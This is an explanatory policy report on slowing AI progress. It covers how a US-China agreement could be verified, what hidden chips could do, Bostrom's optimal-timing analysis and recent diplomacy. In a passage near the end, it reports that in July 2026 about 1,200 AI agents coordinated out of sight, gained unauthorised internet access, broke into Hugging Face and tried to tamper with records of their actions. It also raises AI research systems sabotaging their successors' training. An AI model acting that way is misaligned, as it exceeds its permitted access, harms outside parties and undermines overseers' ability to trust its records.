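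Governments could instead prepare for a deal without committing to one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that near-term research and policy work could make a later agreement cheaper and less likely to expose each country's secrets. Preparing should appeal even to governments that doubt an intelligence explosion is near.

But the race would continue during the preparations, and the warning might come too late for governments to use them. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop. In Chan and colleagues' model, AI progress reaches ten times its starting speed about 17 months after full automation. If governments began work on monitoring only when they saw the acceleration, the acceleration could be nearly over before they finished.

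### What inspectors could see

How well an agreement could be checked depends on what it limits.

| What inspectors would check | How | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Ready, if governments allow visits |
| New chips | Inspectors in factories, sales records | Mostly ready, if governments allow access |
| Whether chips run existing models or train new ones | Changes to the connections between chips | In development |
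| What a training run is doing | Security features in chips, devices attached to them | Needs development and testing |
| Secret projects and small experiments | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Available, but unreliable |
| New ideas | No dependable method | Not ready |

Monitoring a training run is difficult because a company won't show its model to a foreign inspector. One solution is a device that records the data passing between chips and seals the record. Inspectors pick pieces of the record at random and repeat the calculations that produced them on a computer both sides trust. If the results match the work the company declared, the rest of the record stays sealed.

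Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the work. Suppose a company secretly uses 1 percent of its computing for a forbidden project, and inspectors check 500 pieces chosen at random from all of it. The chance that they miss the project is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. This assumes that a device records all the computing and that a check always recognises forbidden work.

A simpler method is to modify data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Training a large model requires much more communication between chips than running one, so slower connections could prevent training. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* reports that parts of this work are in progress but much remains to be done. The method may also become less effective, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time running the model.

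States could eventually check compliance using six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, two kinds of attached device, and three methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. No single method would have to be perfect, because if each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the six together would miss one violation in 64.

However, using more methods produces more false alarms. If each of the six methods raised one false alarm every 20 years, together they would raise one about every three years. An agreement between countries that distrust each other would need a way to investigate alarms calmly.

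Some limits would remain very hard to check. Few armies, for example, would let a rival examine the software in their drones. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons.

A state would struggle to get around an agreement by training a frontier model on scattered phones and home computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to use in secret.

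### What the hidden chips could do

If inspectors found 98.5 percent of the chips, a government could still be hiding the other 1.5 percent. AI Futures Project estimates, according to Alexander, that a secret project with these chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, these could repeat Grok 4's training in a month and perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in a year. A training run of that size would be very large by 2025 standards, but frontier runs would be around 20 times larger by 2029 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

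The secret project would make much slower research progress. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the secret project would have about one two-hundredth as much research computing as everyone else. If research effort falls in proportion to computing and λ is 0.75, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, the project would need about 53 years on its own to make the algorithmic progress that everyone else would make in one.

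So the delay depends mostly on how many better algorithms the project can get from outside. The table shows how long it would be until the hidden chips could train a dangerous model in a one-year run. Nobody knows how much computing such a model would need, so the table's two requirements are only illustrations. Both are stated for the algorithms available when the deal begins.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Dangerous model needs 10^30 operations | Dangerous model needs 10^31 operations |
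|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3-fold | 5 years | 7 years |
| 2-fold | 7 years | 11 years |
| 1.35-fold | 17 years | 25 years |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the usual estimate, the hidden chips would become dangerous in well under a decade in both cases. The estimate of more than a decade is plausible only if the agreement greatly slows the algorithmic progress that reaches the secret project. AI Futures Project accepts this, and it is one of the main reasons Plan A improves AI mostly by adding chips.

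The table leaves out some of the project's difficulties. Chips fail with use, replacements would have to come from factories under inspection, and experiments would take computing away from training. The table also leaves out the possibility that someone discovers a completely different design that needs far less computing. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that such discoveries have been rare. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give this reply some support, since most of the progress they could explain came from algorithms that work best at large scale. But that evidence comes from years when researchers had more chips every year and less reason to look for designs that work with few.

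AI Futures Project is unsure about these estimates. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects, and that further work could improve the analysis significantly.

### The chips everyone can see

The chips that inspectors have found could be a greater danger than the hidden ones, because a government that expelled the inspectors would still have its data centres. In the scenario, half of the world's chips in 2029 could do a year of the secret project's work in less than two days.

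Plan A lets companies and countries keep adding chips through the 2030s, while the list of powerful but banned techniques grows longer. Forethought calls this build-up "dry tinder". Someone who broke the rules could combine the chips and the techniques almost at once. Forethought warns that a single project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, and that the number of projects able to try would keep growing.

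Plan A includes some deterrence. Each side's newest computers would be in places where the other could destroy them, so a government that broke the deal would risk losing the chips it wanted to use. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It works well against an open break, which the other side would notice when its inspectors were sent home, but poorly against a secret intelligence explosion that takes only a week. The other government would have to detect the explosion, believe the evidence and decide to attack within days.

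In a variant of Plan A, governments would tightly restrict the supply of chips, leaving fewer available for rapid AI development if the deal collapsed. They would let algorithms improve slowly with the chips available. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a supporter of this approach estimates that it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. But better algorithms make hidden chips dangerous, as the table shows. Compared with Plan A, the variant therefore carries less risk from a government that breaks the deal openly but more from one that cheats in secret.

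### Should researchers publish their ideas?

Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that none of them can hide a dangerous breakthrough. A critic in the same discussion objects that AI research advances through publication, and that an efficient enough algorithm would make limits on data centres useless. He cites the Transformer, which Google researchers published and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success on. He would instead let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, and would have the United States and China post officials in each other's laboratories.

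One of Plan A's authors replies that the plan already tries hard to slow algorithmic progress. He says stopping researchers from discussing their ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but he would consider stricter rules if governments were willing to adopt them.

Another participant points out a more basic problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about an extremely efficient algorithm as soon as someone found it. Either could then run it in secret, using far more computing power than a criminal group or small company could hide. The critic concedes that this would be very bad, but thinks that any delay before such an algorithm appeared would still be worthwhile.

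Publishing research would make it easier for both governments to catch companies that break the rules, but it would also help any secret project that reads the papers. The choice depends on whether companies or governments are more likely to cheat. MIRI's approach of limiting the research itself would avoid part of this dilemma, but inspectors would then have to find out what researchers were thinking about.

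Other critics want a much longer delay. AI Futures Project describes Plan S, a delay of more than 25 years, as a serious alternative that might even be better than Plan A. The disagreement is partly about how to use the time. One critic would use it to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, so that they could solve the problem of controlling AI. A Plan A author answers that raising the intelligence of most of the population would be very unlikely even within 60 years, and that a few enhanced geniuses might build superintelligence sooner.

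*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much safety work gets done during it and how much speed developers can give up for safety. Under Plan A, AI systems as capable as the best human researchers would do much of that work. Under MIRI's draft, nobody would build such systems during the halt, so people would have to do the work themselves. Progress would be slower, but they wouldn't have to trust an AI before anyone had established that it was safe.

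### What happened to earlier agreements

Arms control suggests that countries can check limits on large objects even when they distrust each other. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of missiles, bombers and warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Data centres are large, like missile bases, but research on algorithms is more like research on germs, since a small laboratory can do it and much of it has peaceful uses.

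An agreement can collapse even when its inspections are good. Russia suspended New START in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, little more than two years after it took effect, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its main commitments. Both examples support the view in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that the breakdown of an AI agreement is a larger risk than a secret project, and an underrated one.

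Plan A would have to survive at least two American presidential elections before 2040. A new president could decide that the United States was giving up too much, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. The collapse of Plan A could have worse consequences, because the Iran deal reduced Iran's stock of nuclear material, whereas Plan A would leave both sides with far more chips than they started with. A government that quit MIRI's halt would have less to use, but the halt would probably have to last through more elections.

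Limiting AI would also cost some of the world's most valuable companies a great deal of money, whereas governments could destroy nuclear warheads without making anyone poorer. Plan A partly avoids this problem because companies could keep selling better models and the economy would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

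In September 2026 the United States and China discussed AI within their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegations. They discussed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

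Days later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue, though they described the dialogue's subject slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement that calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a Chinese statement that calls it an "AI Dialogue".

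An incident channel needs rules about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, lists similar questions for negotiators to settle in the November talks: how to define a "major risk", how quickly to report an incident, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that fails to report.

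On November 10 Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could help a future slowdown more than the incident channel, because governments must agree on how to measure capability before they can raise a capability ceiling together.

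Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

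The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Harack and colleagues expect this kind of promise to be the hardest to verify, because the evidence would be inside weapons and command systems.

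United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

So far the talks concern accidents and testing, while the United States and China are still in conflict over the chips that an agreement would have to control. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China objected. China is also trying to make more of its own chips, and the more it makes, the more any joint control would depend on American inspectors getting into Chinese factories.

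Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow. According to VOA, he believes cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the American frontier to think it can catch up. Alexander draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same gap, since he expects a country that is behind to welcome a tie. Both could be right at different times. China might refuse a deal while it expects to catch up and accept one if AI progress began to accelerate at American companies, but by then the United States would have more to give up.

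Trump shows little interest in a common limit. At the summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that people had to watch it carefully. The American and Chinese armed forces are talking more often, and met in early November to discuss crisis communications. But they have made slow progress even on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

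## What would be gained and lost by slowing down?

Slowing AI down would give people more time to prepare for its dangers, but cures and higher living standards would arrive later. After a delay, a century of progress could still happen in a decade, but it would start later. A lasting limit on the speed of research could prevent progress that fast.

### Progress by 2040

The table shows technological progress from the start of 2027 to the start of 2040, measured in years at the old pace. The dates and speeds are illustrative.

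| Path | Years of progress by 2040 | When a century's worth is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 13 | 2127 |
| Three times the old pace from 2030 | 33 | 2062 |
| Ten times the old pace from 2035 | 58 | 2044 |
| Ten times the old pace from 2030 | 103 | 2039 |

Postponing the tenfold speed by five years would mean 45 fewer years of progress by 2040, but the full century of progress would arrive only four and a half years later. Holding the speed at three times the old pace would delay that century of progress by more than 20 years.

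A halt like the one in MIRI's draft would keep the world fairly close to the path it would follow without acceleration. Technology would still change, because people have barely begun to use the AI they have. Rodriguez and Cox write that even if AI were frozen at today's capabilities, it would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. For comparison, Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, and the median member of each expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, the economy would be 38 percent larger after 13 years.

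A compulsory wait between generations of AI would delay the acceleration but not cap it. At today's pace, a 60-day wait could slow AI progress by at most 40 percent. If it did so from 2027, AI that would have arrived in 2030 would arrive in 2032. If the pace then rose to ten times the old one, there would still be 85 years' worth of progress by 2040.

### Growth under Plan A

Under Plan A, companies sell AI that matches human experts long before superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033. Countries limit growth to one doubling a year with a fixed number of tradable permits for computing power. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote from the scenario that puts the growth in world output during the 2030s at about 200-fold, an average of 70 percent a year.

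Much of that growth would come from having more machines. Since a century of progress multiplies productivity by only three and a half, robots, chips and other inputs would have to increase about 57-fold to account for the rest.

The growth rate of research labour is a better test of whether Plan A allows a century of progress in a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research effort has to double about once a year, or 1.3 times a year when they allow for physical work. Under Plan A, the population of expert-level AI systems doubles once or twice a year. That would probably be enough if a constant share of them did research and laboratory capacity did not limit their work. The default path depends on the same conditions.

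The growth figures come from the group's own economic model and are far higher than in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, where growth reaches about 10 percent a year in 2040. If the group is right, people would still experience rapid change during its slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and that everyone receives a dividend from the new wealth.

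Growth this fast could also upset the balance between countries. Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* that if the United States grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all the countries can monitor.

Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like its plan happens. Even if it does, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

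### What gets harder at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it greatly affects the value of present and future lives. Their examples include new weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and a race to claim resources in space. Some of these challenges need careful thought as well as quick action. For instance, if digital minds ever deserved political rights, giving each copy one vote would give most of the power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

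*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human decisions would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, though it does not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Elections would not speed up, so a four-year presidential term would span 40 years' worth of technological change. AI advisers could help leaders understand their options, but the leaders would still need time to argue and agree.

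Defences that depend on physical work could also fall behind. Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each patient. Cases that double every five days would grow about 4,000-fold during a two-month wait for doses, even if AI designed the vaccine on the first day. Computer security is more balanced because AI can write a software fix as quickly as it can write an attack.

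People could also lose track of what automated researchers are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues worry that a badly behaved system doing AI research could sabotage the training of its successors. If checking a model takes three months and a new one arrives every month, three newer models will have arrived by the time each check is finished.

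Speed also makes a small lead more valuable. If technology advances ten times faster than before, a country six months ahead of its rival has the equivalent of a five-year lead at the old pace. This could be enough to win a war, and a rival that expected to fall that far behind might attack first. Power could also become concentrated within a country. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but an army of loyal machines would remove that check.

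Slowing down would help most where people mainly need time, such as for building vaccine factories and running safety checks. It would do less about concentrated power, since a dictator with a robot army would be as secure after a slow transition as after a fast one. Governments would have to use the extra time to spread control more widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, distributing data centres across democratic countries and making sure many parties keep access to the best AI.

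### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths that could have been prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

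Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. A 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, so launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33 percent.

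But the choice isn't only between launching now and never launching, since safety research could reduce the risk during a delay. Bostrom calculates the delay that gives people now alive the most years of life:

best delay = (1 ÷ g) × ln(p × (m + g) ÷ (m − n))

The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In it, p is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and g is how fast safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m before superintelligence and n afterwards.

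| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These delays are short partly because the formula overestimates how many people would die while waiting. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, to give an average of 40 remaining years. The actual death rate is about 0.8 percent, since most people now alive will die several decades from now.

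Suppose the risk of dying from the launch is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Launching immediately gives a person an 80 percent chance of surviving. After a year's wait, the launch risk is 18 percent. With Bostrom's death rate, the chance of surviving both the year and the launch is still 80 percent, so there is little reason to wait. With the true death rate, that chance rises to 81.4 percent, and the best delay under the formula increases from eight months to about 11 years. This is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If the risk starts at 5 percent, launching immediately is still best.

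Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who cares about future generations has reason to wait longer, because extinction would prevent them all from existing and a delay would not. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity. If those other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and the only aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, then a 20 percent risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about 29 years. Binder still finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one.

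Superintelligence also differs from surgery in that nobody could opt out of it, and people's interests in its timing conflict. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want it early than people who are young and comfortable. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads him as mostly in favour of rushing, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

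Fewer people would die during a slowdown if medicine kept advancing. Alexander imagines cures for cancer by 2035 under Plan A, five years before superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds during the pause. He doubts that deaths would fall so quickly, because new treatments still have to go through trials and reach patients.

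### The jump at the end of a pause

A pause could postpone AI progress and then release most of it at once. Suppose a treaty stopped large training runs for five years, but factories doubled the world's stock of AI chips every year and researchers tripled the efficiency of algorithms every year. When the treaty ended, companies could train with nearly 8,000 times as much effective compute as before. If each tenfold increase adds 15 ECI points, the best score would rise by about 58 points, equal to four years of progress at the recent pace. Most of that gain could arrive in a single generation of models, before anyone had experience with the systems in between.

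The jump would be smaller if researchers need large training runs to keep improving algorithms, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. Governments could also make it smaller by restricting chips and research as well as training, or by lifting the limits gradually. Plan A avoids a long halt, but its growing stock of chips carries a similar risk if the agreement collapses.

### Who would control the slowdown?

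Governments could abuse the powers they need to enforce a slowdown. An official who can shut down a data centre could use that power against a political opponent's company. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could make the world more totalitarian. He also warns that exempting national security would push AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it and a coup might be easier. But unrestricted AI development could also leave a few people with enormous power. Rules that applied only to the largest data centres, including military ones, would limit both dangers.

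A temporary halt might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. Competition would normally end such a delay, but a single international authority would have no competitors. Setting an expiry date for the halt would help, though it could force a launch before the systems were safe.

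Slowing down could benefit whoever ignores the rules, and AI work might move to less cautious countries or secret projects. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects under Plan A. This argument depends on the open projects continuing to improve, so it would not apply to a complete halt.

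Other dangers would continue during a slowdown. Alexander gives nuclear war and engineered pandemics as examples of threats that advanced AI might help prevent. He thinks they matter much less than AI over the next five years and would outweigh the benefit of making AI safer only after decades of delay. Expert-level AI could work on these threats in the meantime, which is another advantage of a slowdown over a complete halt.

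### Early or late?

The timing of a pause can matter as much as its length. Suppose technology would otherwise start advancing at ten times the old pace in 2030. A one-year pause in 2028 that delays this to 2031 would mean nine fewer years of progress by 2040, measured at the old pace. A pause in 2033 that returns technology to its old pace for a year would lose the same amount. The better date is therefore the one when a year of work reduces the danger most.

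Bostrom thinks slowing down would be most useful just after developers have built a dangerously capable system but before they put it into wide use. Safety researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which findings will still apply. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three and a half months and 25 percent a year for the next 12 months. A starting risk of 20 percent would fall to about 10 percent over that period. At 5 percent a year, the rate he assumes for research before such a system exists, it would fall only to about 19 percent.

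He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best course includes reaching the dangerous level sooner, because safety research becomes more productive at that level. But he assumes this burst of safety progress rather than measuring it. Reaching that level sooner would also leave governments less time to prepare.

A late pause would also have to cover companies' internal use of their AI models, where the feedback loop runs. A company with a short lead could not pause alone for long. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

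An early pause could also weaken political support for a later one. If nothing seems to go wrong, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Governments can avoid this by working out early how to check compliance and deciding later whether to pause.

Developers could let test results determine the length of the pause. In Bostrom's simulations, a developer that launches early after good results and waits after bad ones does better than one that fixes the date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because the developer can launch sooner when the tests go well.

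### Speeding up defences instead

Governments and companies could also try to speed up defences without slowing everything else. Against engineered diseases, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling advanced protective equipment, building systems to detect new pathogens, and installing far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. None of this requires more advanced AI. Manufacturing and installation take time, so the work has to begin before the threat appears. These defences would also help against natural pandemics, even if an intelligence explosion never came.

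Safety research could grow quickly because it now receives so little computing power. Judging by the share Anthropic disclosed for one week of July 2026, the company could double its safety computing by diverting about 6 percent of what its other AI research uses. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could speed up safety research too, though people would have to be able to trust the systems doing the work.

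The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. A developer could release tools for finding software flaws to defenders before anyone else, or hold back a model with dangerous biological knowledge until it had good safeguards against misuse. Such choices need not slow AI progress overall, but they require developers to know what a model can do before they release it.

This approach helps least against a concentration of power, since better masks and software won't stop a leader with an automated army. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries and companies need to agree to share power before an intelligence explosion. As long as nobody knows who will come out ahead, each of them has a reason to accept limits on the winner.
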